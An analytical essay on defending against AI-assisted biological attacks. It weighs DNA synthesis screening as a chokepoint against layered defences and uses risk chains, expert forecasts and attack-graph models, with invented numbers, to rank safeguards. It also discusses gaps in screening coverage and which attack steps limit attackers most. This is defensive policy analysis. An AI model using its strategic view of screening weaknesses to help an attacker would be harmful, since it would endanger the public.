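In DNA synthesis screening, a company compares the requested sequence with known dangerous ones, verifies the customer's identity, and refuses or reports suspicious orders.

The main argument for screening as a chokepoint comes from *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Its writers work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity projects, including new screening technology, so they have a stake in the conclusion. With research partners, they spent several months assessing more than 200 other points where defenders could intervene, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA.

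They give three reasons. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, while many other supplies matter only for a narrow class of pathogens. An order for DNA also shows both who the customer is and what they want, whereas a seller of ordinary laboratory equipment learns little about how a buyer will use it. Finally, gene-length DNA is hard to make well, so only about 200 companies supply it, most of them in a few countries.

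In attack graph terms, only the first reason makes the DNA supply a chokepoint. The other two explain why defenders could enforce a block there, which they could not do for several of the minimal cuts in the patent by Albanese and colleagues. IFP also calls commercial synthesis a "single bottleneck" because the paths converge there, not because ordering DNA is hard.

IFP sees vaccines, treatments and protective equipment as the long-term solution, but developing and distributing them will take years. Screening could delay attackers in the meantime.

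Screening also appears to be good value. IFP cites analyses by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe, which estimate that each £1 spent on mandatory screening in the UK would prevent £3.50 of harm, a net benefit of £150 million a year. In another study IFP cites, AI assistance cut the average cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18. These figures support spending on screening, but they do not show whether an extra pound would do more good there or in disease surveillance.

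Many people with different interests want screening to be compulsory. The signatories of an open letter announced in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The costs of such a rule would fall mostly on the DNA companies rather than the AI companies.

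### Why partial screening might still work

A cut's guarantee holds only if the defender blocks every step in it. Nobody expects every DNA company in the world to screen, so IFP needs a different argument for its target of having more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers by 2030.

IFP argues that screening blocks orders, deters people who fear being caught, and helps police find those who try. The essay compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Auto theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars those were. IFP likewise wants attackers to be unsure which companies screen.

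The comparison with LoJack is weaker than it looks. If 2% of cars have transmitters, a professional thief who steals 50 cars has about a 64% chance of taking at least one that does, but someone planning a biological attack might need only one successful order. In IFP's own model, screening by a small share of companies achieves almost nothing, the opposite of what happened with LoJack.

IFP and Sentinel Bio built that model with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. It is a Markov chain, a process that moves from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The attacker may give up or be arrested before ordering. If he orders from a company that does not screen, or one whose screening fails, he gets the material. If a company refuses the order, it may report him. If it doesn't, he can try again.

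This example uses invented numbers to show how such a chain behaves. Suppose attackers pick companies at random, a company that screens orders recognises a dangerous one 90% of the time, and half of the attackers who are refused are caught or give up. The rest try again with the same odds.

| Share of companies that screen | Chance that one order is refused | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
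|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% | 71% |
| 80% | 72% | 44% |
| 100% | 90% | 18% |

Raising coverage from 0% to 20% lowers the attacker's chances by 10 points, while raising it from 80% to 100% lowers them by 26. In IFP's model, too, risk falls much faster once coverage passes 50 to 60%. Reporting matters as much as refusing because, if refusals had no consequences, a patient attacker would eventually succeed at any level of coverage in the table.

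The calculation assumes that attackers choose companies at random. If they could tell which companies screen, partial coverage would protect very little, so IFP treats uncertainty about who screens as a separate condition for screening to succeed. IFP also requires that 90% of companies correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. According to IFP, an attacker can obtain the material if any one of the three conditions fails.

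### The case for several layers

RAND, an American research organisation, published a plan with nine measures in August 2026. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* groups them by purpose: managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring attacks. Steph Guerra, who led the work, told Axios that "we need this layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches."

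One reason to use several layers of defence is that attackers differ. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes an analysis, apparently by RAND, of nine layered defences. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme mostly cannot be blocked this way and has to be deterred. The team therefore counts public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, since a government has less reason to launch an attack that the target country can contain quickly.

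IFP's model, by contrast, follows an attacker who orders from a commercial company. The model fits an individual or a small group better than a state with its own laboratories.

Layers also provide protection where the DNA check doesn't apply. Guerra is particularly concerned about biological data and software that anyone can download, and suggests tiered access, in which only legitimate scientists can use the data most open to misuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis of specialised biological AI tools, which found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The same openness helps researchers develop medicines, so restricting these tools would also hinder that work.

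Other groups divide the work differently but reach similar conclusions. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall and McQuade, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, organises its recommendations under prevention, detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), response and resilience. DNA screening is one of four topics under prevention, alongside general-purpose AI models, biological data and biological AI tools. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in areas including disease surveillance, medical countermeasures, forensics and model safeguards. Guerra argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) that governments should build the layers of defence before AI's dangerous abilities in biology become undeniable.

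If layers fail independently, several weaker ones can stop more attackers than one strong one. Three layers that each stop 70% of attackers would together let through 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), while a single layer that stops 95% would let through 5%.

But layers may all fail against the same people. Suppose that a fifth of attackers can defeat all three layers, and that each layer stops 87.5% of the others. Each layer still stops 70% of all attackers, so it looks just as good when tested alone, yet about 20% get through all three. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind would barely help, because nearly everyone who gets through the first three would get through it too. To counter those attackers, defenders need a layer that works differently, such as deterrence or a fast public health response.

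This makes the number of layers a poor guide to how strong a defence is, since several of nine measures could fail together. The mix of ways to block, detect and deter attacks in RAND's plan is a better argument for it than the number of measures.

### Chains of steps and the people who could complete them

The dispute depends partly on who the likely attackers are. Researchers often describe a biological attack as a risk chain, a series of steps from intent to harm. In this model the attacker must succeed at every step, so the product rule applies.

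Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used such a chain to ask whether an attack, if one happens, is more likely to come from the many people with few resources or from the few states and other organisations with a great deal of money and skill.

Each actor in their model has a level of power, which follows a power law, so weak actors greatly outnumber strong ones. The chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from nearly zero to nearly one. Let *n* be the number of actors at some level of power, *p* their chance of completing each step, and *N* the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the expected number of successful attacks from actors at that level is *n* × *p*^*N*.

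Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose that 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing any given step, and 10 powerful actors each have a 90% chance. If all of them tried once, the expected number of successes would be:

| Steps in the chain | Successes by weak actors | Successes by powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
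| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

With five steps, almost all the risk comes from the ten powerful actors, but with three, the weak actors contribute more. Sandberg and Nelson found this pattern in their full model. If an attack occurred, its expected perpetrator would be a powerful actor, but weaker actors could quickly become the larger source of risk as the number of steps fell.

They also considered steps of unequal difficulty and found that the hardest step is the main limit on actors. Suppose a weak actor has a 90% chance at each of two steps and a 1% chance at a third. The chance of completing all three is 0.8%. If a new tool raised the chance at the third step to 90%, the total would be 73%, about ninety times higher. Making the other two steps certain would raise the total only to 1%.

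AI could change who the most likely attacker is as well as the total risk, because a system that reliably handled one step would in effect shorten the chain, and weaker actors would gain most. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting but still lack expertise and practical skill. Organised groups can pool abilities, and insiders can get past checks on identity and authorisation. States probably gain less in relative terms, although even a small improvement could matter a lot to a programme that already has specialists and equipment.

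The two sides' recommendations fit different parts of this model. If chains are short and weak actors cause most of the risk, a measure that adds a hard step for them, such as DNA screening, could prevent much of the harm. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument explicitly, attributing most of the risk to non-state actors and so favouring screening, safeguards on AI models, and more intelligence work. If chains stay long, most of the remaining risk comes from powerful actors, whom screening affects least.

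Sandberg and Nelson's model cannot show which of these is right, because nobody has data on how many people or governments want to cause a pandemic. The model uses the power law in place of that data. It also assumes that the steps are independent, although someone who has the skill for one step probably has the skill for others.

### What forecasters expect safeguards to achieve

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the effect of safeguards directly. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first unconditionally and then under various assumptions.

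| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI gives half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory ability | 1.25% |
| The same laboratory ability, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, not the 1.5%, because the question about safeguards was conditional on the laboratory ability, not the test result. Based on these medians, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about nine tenths.

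The safeguards had two parts. Developers of the most advanced models would have to keep them proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Major economies would also require DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate assumes both parts are in place, so it cannot show how much screening alone would contribute. It suggests that the two layers would work well together, but not that either one is a chokepoint.

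The first part of the package also looks harder to achieve than when the experts answered. Developers have since released the weights of capable models, as the maker of Kimi K3 did in 2026, and nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded.

The experts expected AI to match the top virologists on the test between 2030 and 2040, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts might therefore imply a risk of 1.5% rather than 0.3%, though a test of troubleshooting questions is only indirect evidence of what people could do with a model. A later experiment also made forecasters a little less worried.

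In that experiment, a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, 153 novices did laboratory work for eight weeks with or without access to mid-2025 AI models. The models did not significantly improve the novices' chances of completing the full set of tasks, though they helped with some intermediate steps. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results. The generalists had predicted the results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts, which is a reason to be cautious about the experts' medians in the table.

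The forecasters also expected that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the probability of a large outbreak would only double. One explanation is that they think much of the risk comes from people who already have the skills, or from steps the trial does not measure. If so, a single chain in which every attacker is a novice would oversimplify the risk they see.

IFP's writers, who helped fund the trial, would bet that it is "the last null finding of its kind". Models have improved considerably since mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about current ones.

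GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk from lone attackers only, using a simple model that combines historical cases with expert estimates. In its main scenario, AI gives an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree a dangerous laboratory ability and helps them plan an attack. The annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. In the model, this adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The paper also finds that safeguards could significantly lower the risk.

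This is a much larger toll than the threshold in the forecasting study, which counts an epidemic that kills 100,000 people and one that kills 100 million as the same event. A safeguard that made epidemics smaller, such as faster vaccine production, might save many lives without changing the forecast probability much.

### How well screening works and whom it covers

At the end of 2026, the evidence on effectiveness, one of IFP's three conditions for screening, is fairly encouraging. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four recently updated screening programs on short sequences that AI had altered to be hard to recognise. Two of them reliably detected sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, which exceeded what the US government's 2024 framework asked for. The other two improved after further upgrades. Horvitz still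 sees an urgent need for new approaches because AI design tools continue to advance.

Testing a screening program requires an agreed definition of which sequences are dangerous. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, published in 2026, compares how four screening systems classified 1.1 million sequences. The systems agreed on more than 80%. For the rest, one company might refuse an order that another would accept. Specialists from industry and government are now reviewing the disputed sequences to produce a common standard.

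Good screening software helps little if companies don't run it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private organisations developed the first screening programs in the mid-2000s for companies to use voluntarily. IFP concludes that two decades of voluntary effort have not produced enough coverage.

American rules became stricter on November 5, 2026, when the White House issued a new national policy. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan explain it in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

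- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that a federal standards agency, NIST, has verified;
- verify its customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised. NIST will test suppliers instead of relying on their assurances, and a grantee who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

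The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and uncovered customers may choose to screen everyone, but nothing requires them to. A future administration could also revise the policy, since no statute requires it. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and bipartisan bills in both chambers would do much of this.

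A law that covered every American supplier would still fall far short of IFP's target of 80% screening coverage. By IFP's count, about 25% of companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the European Union. If all of these companies screened, coverage would be 69%, so reaching 80% also depends on companies elsewhere. Some of those companies already screen voluntarily, and IFP expects a substantial benefit from about 70% coverage.

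American rules may have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that suppliers in other countries may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. IFP knows of a German supplier that began using better screening software because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. The UK, the EU and New Zealand are developing their own rules.

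The American policy may conflict with one of IFP's conditions. Researchers with federal grants have to know which suppliers are certified, but IFP advises governments against publicly listing the companies that screen. A law that covered everyone would remove most of the conflict, because an attacker would then have to assume that any American supplier might check the order.

### Whether anyone has computed a cut

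None of these writers sets out an attack graph for biology and calculates which set of safeguards would close every path, so their claims about chokepoints are judgements about where paths converge.

IFP comes closest. Building on earlier work by RAND, it tried to rank more than 200 possible points of intervention. But its essay gives only the top choice and the reasons for it. It doesn't list the pathways or give the other points' scores. The Markov chain gives explicit probabilities, but only for the step of obtaining DNA. It estimates how effectively improved screening would block that step, but not how many attack paths go through it.

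The essay also names other places that need protection, including collections of live pathogens, which it calls "a comparably important chokepoint". If some attack paths involve synthetic DNA and others involve existing pathogens, a complete cut would have to include both. IFP says a small risk would remain even with 90% coverage, and recommends defence in depth, with controls on AI models, pathogen collections and contract laboratories as well as better detection and treatment.

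Five months later, Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) went further, arguing that new laboratory techniques have made screening of gene-length orders "insufficient as a standalone safeguard". Sentinel Bio still backs its original plan, with stronger screening, but it has started a programme on other chokepoints and says it might give screening lower priority if screening became less reliable. This change of view within five months suggests that a biological chokepoint can be temporary, so a cut computed in June might have been incomplete by November.

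Risk chains do not help to find a cut either, because in a chain with one path every step is a cut by construction, as every tactic was in SaferAI's models. Sandberg and Nelson's work can therefore show which actors a barrier would stop, but not whether there is a way around it. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes a diagram of several pathways to harm, with a line marking the change from planning to physical work, but the diagram is simplified to help officials match policies to stages. RAND's plan sorts safeguards by what they do to an attacker, which helps to spot a missing kind of defence but does not show whether the nine together close every path.

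The answer also depends on which attacker goal the graph uses. If the goal is to release a pathogen, vaccines and surveillance come after the end of the graph and cannot be part of any cut. If the goal is mass death, every path has to get past the public health response, which becomes a chokepoint for both lone attackers and states, much as recovery did in Matsuoka's analysis of AI agents. The response would still be imperfect, and IFP doubts it could be ready soon.

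The two sides therefore disagree less about which safeguards are needed than about which to fund first. IFP's best argument for starting with DNA screening is that so few people work on it that a little more money could achieve a lot. By its count, fewer than 50 people in the world work on the problem full-time, and it found no one working full-time on benchtop synthesizers. This argument holds even if screening would not cut every path to an attack. Defenders of layers would have to show that some other measure offers more for the same money, and the forecasts do not compare safeguards in that way.

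A full calculation would need a published list of attack paths, and specialists have good reason not to publish one. According to IFP, the results of several tests of DNA companies remain private, partly to avoid revealing specific weaknesses. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the evidence for a chokepoint.

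## Can the graph be trusted?

The argument over DNA screening depends on which routes to a pandemic exist, and few people can see the evidence. Every ranking based on attack paths has this weakness to some degree, because whoever draws the graph may get it wrong. Severity scores don't need a graph, and defence in depth allows for missing routes, but cuts and step-by-step estimates depend heavily on the graph being right.

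Jackson and colleagues held a workshop on these problems with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They published the results in September 2026 in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which aims to clarify the open questions rather than answer them. The answers to several of these questions affect which safeguard ranks highest.

### Routes nobody listed

An example graph has two routes from start to goal. One goes through node 1 and then node 3, and the other through node 2 and then node 3. Both end with the line from node 3 to the goal, so a defender who blocks that line has a complete cut with a single safeguard.

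Now suppose that a line also runs from node 2 straight to the goal, and the analyst didn't know about it. The cut fails because an attacker can go from the start to node 2 to the goal without meeting the safeguard. The smallest complete cuts now contain two lines each. There are four of them, and three include the line from the start to node 2, which had looked like a poor choice because blocking it left the route through node 1 open.

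People are bad at noticing this kind of gap. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), first published in 1978, found that people shown diagrams of things that could go wrong were "quite insensitive" to what the diagrams left out. This limits what an expert review can achieve. The specialist who caught SaferAI's three falsified probabilities was checking numbers in front of him, which is easier than noticing a missing step.

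Large graphs almost certainly contain missing or false links. *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets* (2012) uses ε for the probability that an analyst is wrong about whether two points in a network are connected. A network of 1,000 points has almost 500,000 pairs, so even if ε is only one in a thousand, the analyst will be wrong about roughly 500 of them. The paper suggests multiplying the chance that an attack spreads along each known link by 1 − ε, and giving each pair without a known link a small chance, multiplied by ε, instead of zero.

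In the five-point graph, this correction would add a faint line from node 2 to the goal and another from the start to the goal. Blocking all five known lines would then still leave a path to the goal. The correction uses the same ε for every pair, so it can't be used to tell which missing link is real. But it favours safeguards that protect the goal itself, because these cover every line into the goal, including any missing from the graph. The authorization gate in Matsuoka's analysis of AI agents has this advantage.

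Published diagrams of catastrophic AI risks are often selective by design. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) contains flowcharts for six kinds of risk, each based on one example scenario. The flowchart for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers only biological ones. Such a chart can help officials find places to intervene, but it can't show that every route to catastrophe passes through one of those places.

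Jackson and colleagues report that many current models may give only lower bounds on risk, because modelers can cover just a fraction of the possible scenarios. They consider lower bounds useful for comparing safeguards, though not for showing that a system is safe. But the five-point graph shows that comparisons based on a lower bound can also be wrong. An analyst who misses the line from node 2 to the goal underestimates both the total risk and the value of blocking the line into node 2, but overestimates the value of blocking the line from node 3.

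### How finely to divide the steps

The level of detail an analyst chooses can also change the ranking, even when no route is missing. Suppose two attacks each have a 34% chance of success. An expert estimates one as three broad steps, each with a 70% chance, and the other as six narrow steps, each of which should get about 84%. If the expert slightly underestimates each narrow step at 75%, the estimate for the second attack falls to 18%, about half that of the first. Safeguards against the second attack would then rank too low.

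Splitting can instead make a branch seem more important when the parts are alternatives joined by OR. In *Fault Trees*, people judged a branch to be more important when the researchers presented it as two branches. An analyst who lists five ways into a network and one way of moving through it may therefore lead readers to overrate the importance of safeguards against entry.

Workshop participants doubted that more detail is worth having while data is so scarce. A very detailed model needs more estimates, and changing one poorly supported estimate can swing its results widely. It can also look more accurate than it is. Touzet and colleagues similarly warn against giving a number too much weight just because it seems precise. But a coarse model hides alternative routes, as SaferAI's broad tactics do, so the right level of detail depends on the decision. A few broad steps may be enough to choose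 between screening and surveillance, but choosing between two kinds of screening takes more detail.

There is also no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which risk, according to Jackson and colleagues, who list fault trees, event trees, chain event graphs, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams. If two groups model the same attack in different ways, even comparing their results is difficult.

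An older exercise shows how much the choice of method can affect a risk ranking. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine et al., 2002) describes how seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant between 1998 and 2001. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, and all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely. The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would require, and ranked the rupture among the most likely because one or two failures could cause it.

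The seventh team also ranked a broken connection between a ship and its unloading arm among the least likely accidents, because it would take more than three failures. Four of the other six teams ranked it the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that describing a risk requires judging how good each barrier is, as well as counting the barriers. Likewise, a path with five easy steps in an attack graph may be more dangerous than one with two hard steps, but an analyst who only counts steps would rank the two-step path as more dangerous.

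### One capability that helps with several steps

Most current models treat the steps of an attack as independent, according to Jackson and colleagues, although AI capabilities tend to improve together. An AI system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

Assuming that an attack's steps succeed independently can reverse a ranking, because it can understate an attack's chance of success. Suppose an attack has two steps, and half of the attackers can use an AI model that raises their chance of completing each step from 10% to 90%. The average chance at each step is 50%, so an analyst who assumes independence calculates 25% for the whole attack. But the same attackers have help with both steps, so the true figure is the average of 81% and 1%, or 41%.

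A defender has the resources for only one of two safeguards. Restricting access to the model would halve the share of attackers who can use it. A check at the second step would cut every attacker's chance of succeeding at that step by 60%, whether or not they use AI.

| Safeguard | Chance of success if the steps are independent | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 41% |
| Restrict access to the model | 9% | 21% |
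| Check at the second step | 10% | 16% |

An analyst who assumes the steps are independent would choose to restrict access, even though the check would have been better. The analyst counts the restriction twice, once at each step, but it removes the same attackers both times.

In principle, the conditional probabilities in the product rule account for this. Among attackers who complete the first step, the chance of completing the second is 82%, not 50%. But that chance falls to 70% once access is restricted, so experts would have to estimate it again for each safeguard. Experts using Murray and colleagues' method already had to make 50 estimates per round for one modest scenario.

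Modelling the connections directly takes a lot of work too. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten inputs has 45. A graph of 32 steps, as in AISI's simulated corporate network, would have 496. Each connection needs its own estimate, and the uncertainty in these estimates can outweigh the benefit of including the connections. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong practical reason to keep models small.

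### Graphs that go out of date

Most risk models describe one likely attack against one assumed defence at one time. Attackers and defenders both adapt, sometimes during a single attack. An analyst can model these changes, but that requires even more estimates. The alternative is to keep the model simple and replace it often, though workshop participants worried that too few people work on risk models to keep up with AI.

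A ranking can become outdated when a weak alternative becomes a strong one. Suppose attackers can complete a step in two independent ways, one with a 10% chance of success and one with a 0.1% chance. A safeguard that stops nine tenths of attempts at the first way cuts the total chance from about 10% to about 1%, so the step looks like a chokepoint. If AI later raises the second way's chance to 10%, the same safeguard cuts the total only from 19% to 11%. It still stops nine tenths of attempts at the first way, but it now prevents less than half of all successes instead of almost nine tenths.

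Anterola and colleagues raise this concern about biological attacks. Attackers may have several ways to obtain and deliver material, so an analyst who gives either stage a single low probability will understate the risk. The main barriers now are physical work and practical skill, which AI affects less than it affects planning. But the researchers think AI design tools and automated laboratories are already eroding these barriers, although none of the work they cite demonstrates a complete weapon. They therefore treat the barriers as temporary and want evaluators to monitor them.

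The models' starting data also goes out of date. Barrett, Murray and colleagues based SaferAI's cyberattack models on records that mostly predate widespread use of AI by attackers, but nobody can collect new data of this kind once attackers use AI routinely. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually be able to measure uplift only through experiments comparing volunteers with and without AI.

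Participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but most thought that events, as well as the calendar, should trigger updates. Such events could include the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, or evidence against one of the model's main assumptions. To make this practical, they suggested recording every assumption with the evidence for it.

### A tentative number for cyberattacks

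In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the thresholds in AI companies' safety policies into a common standard based on expected harm. Their results show how far the available data can support such a calculation.

The estimate of harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks starts with the global cost of cybercrime, estimated at about $500 billion a year with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divides it among ten types of attack. For each type, it multiplies the number of extra attempts that AI would make possible by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm a successful attempt would do. If a developer offered a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to the public, the estimated extra harm would be $67.9 billion a year. This figure is then adjusted for other ways of releasing the model.

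| How the developer releases the model | Extra harm per year, central estimate | Range for a baseline of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Open to the public through the developer's service | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
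| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The order of this safeguard ranking comes straight from its inputs. The researchers chose a multiplier for each form of release, such as 2 for downloadable weights and 0.001 for the least skilled attackers when only vetted users have access, and they describe these multipliers as their own uncited estimates. Changing the baseline scales every row equally, so the order stays the same at every baseline whether or not the multipliers are right.

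Most of the total also has little to do with catastrophic misuse. About 73% comes from phishing, fraud and ordinary malware, and the researchers deliberately leave out defensive uses of AI, which are probably most developed for these attacks. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of that harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. That is still far above the $1 billion the researchers borrow from California's law as a rough reference point, although the law applies that figure to a single incident, not a year's total.

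The researchers also have two different estimates of the chance that an attacker takes over a company's network. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, which suggests 60%. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate phases gives 8.4%. They use the 60% in their totals and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. The simulation starts inside the network, which explains part of the gap, but excluding the break-in from the multiplication raises the result only to about 14%.

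The gap affects the ranking. In their calculation, ransomware attacks on large companies are the third largest source of extra harm, at $12 billion a year. With the lower probability, that harm would be about $1.7 billion, and these attacks would fall to fifth, behind attacks on small companies and ordinary malware.

Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed minimum standard on whether a model can complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget, rather than on the dollar figures. Developers would strengthen safeguards once a model can do this, since none had before 2026. To allow for chance, they would calculate a confidence interval for the success rate and act when its lower end is above zero. This adds less protection than the paper suggests, because the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once. The rule is more likely to miss a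 dangerous model than to flag a harmless one, since a model with a 5% chance of success would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time.

### No number for biology

Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological attacks and decided not to give a number. In cybersecurity, analysts can check all three parts of the calculation (how many attacks occur, how often they succeed and how much harm they do) against some records. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so no such records exist for any of the three. Experts can still estimate each stage, but nobody can check those estimates against outcomes.

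They also looked for a test that could serve the same purpose as AISI's simulated networks, but found none. Such a test would need to cover the whole attack, leave room for better models to score higher, and have support from several organisations. The tests that many companies use mostly measure knowledge and planning, where the best models already score near the maximum on some questions. None of the candidates assessed focuses on delivery.

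The researchers therefore describe the evidence that a biological threshold would require. Experts would have to estimate how much AI raises an attacker's chances at the stages that now limit attackers most, and the combined increase would have to be large even after allowing for the experts' uncertainty. These estimates don't exist yet, so nobody can say with confidence whether a given amount of money would do more good at one of these stages than at another.

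This result applies to more than thresholds. A graph of biological attacks and its chokepoints may be correct, but an analyst can't check them against the historical record.

### Agreeing on the order

Jackson and colleagues offer a reason to use uncertain models. Two models may give very different estimates of total damage but still rank safeguards in the same order. A defender with a limited budget mainly needs that order, so agreement on it "may matter more for decision-making than absolute accuracy". They propose building several models with different structures and assumptions, and trusting the conclusions that most of them share.

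The ammonia plant gives this argument some support. The six teams that estimated frequencies differed by up to four orders of magnitude on the same accident. For example, their figures for the broken connection at the ship's unloading arm ranged from about four in a million to almost six in a thousand per year. Yet all six ranked the same accident as least likely, and four agreed on which was most likely.

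The teams agreed less further down the list. One team ranked the rupture of a ten-inch pipe as the most likely accident, and another ranked it as the second least likely. They differed over pipes partly because they made different assumptions about the pipes' length and how much of the time they were in use. The teams were also ranking accidents by frequency, which is simpler than ranking safeguards by how much harm they prevent.

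More importantly, the teams ranked a common list of accidents that they had agreed on at a workshop, so the comparison could not show whether any team would have missed one. They had also visited the plant, received the same documents and shared some assumptions. Agreement under these conditions shows that the ranking can hold up despite large errors in the numbers, but not that it can hold up when a route is missing.

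The five-point graph shows the difference. Suppose that three analysts disagree widely about the chances of success but all miss the line from node 2 to the goal, and that an attacker always takes the open route most likely to succeed.

| Safeguard | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 | Analyst 1's figures plus the missing line, a 20% route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 40% | 20% |
| A: block the line from node 3 to the goal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
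| B: block the line from the start to node 1 | 8% | 0.5% | 30% | 20% |
| C: block the line from the start to node 2 | 10% | 1% | 40% | 10% |

All three analysts rank A first, B second and C last, even though Analyst 3's estimates are at least 40 times Analyst 2's. They agree because they all left out the same line, and a fourth analyst with the same graph would agree too. If the missing line exists, A and B achieve nothing and only C helps.

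Models in this field may well share assumptions, because few groups build them and those groups borrow from one another. Anterola and colleagues took their probabilities for the phases of a network takeover from SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies, though they acknowledge that the two attacks have different bottlenecks. If both models gave the same phase as the one to defend, that would be only weak evidence for defending it, because one model's probabilities came from the other.

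AI-simulated experts could make the problem worse. Jackson and colleagues note that the simulated experts' estimates reflect their training data and favour well-documented situations. Different groups might ask similar AI models, get similar answers, and mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. The routes the models leave out would probably be ones that nobody has written much about.

Agreement between modellers on how to rank the steps is most informative when they started from different lists of routes and different data. If they shared a list, a defender can still use their agreement to choose which of the listed steps to protect, but not to judge whether protecting it will block the attack.

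### What checking can show

Analysts have several ways to test a graph, and each finds a different kind of mistake.

Sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how the result changes, works best for uncertain numbers. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021) recommends it when the starting probabilities in an attack graph are very uncertain, and as an easy way to prioritise weaknesses in a network. If the same safeguard ranks first across the whole plausible range of an input, the analyst doesn't need a more precise estimate of that input. Participants in the workshop also suggested checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates.

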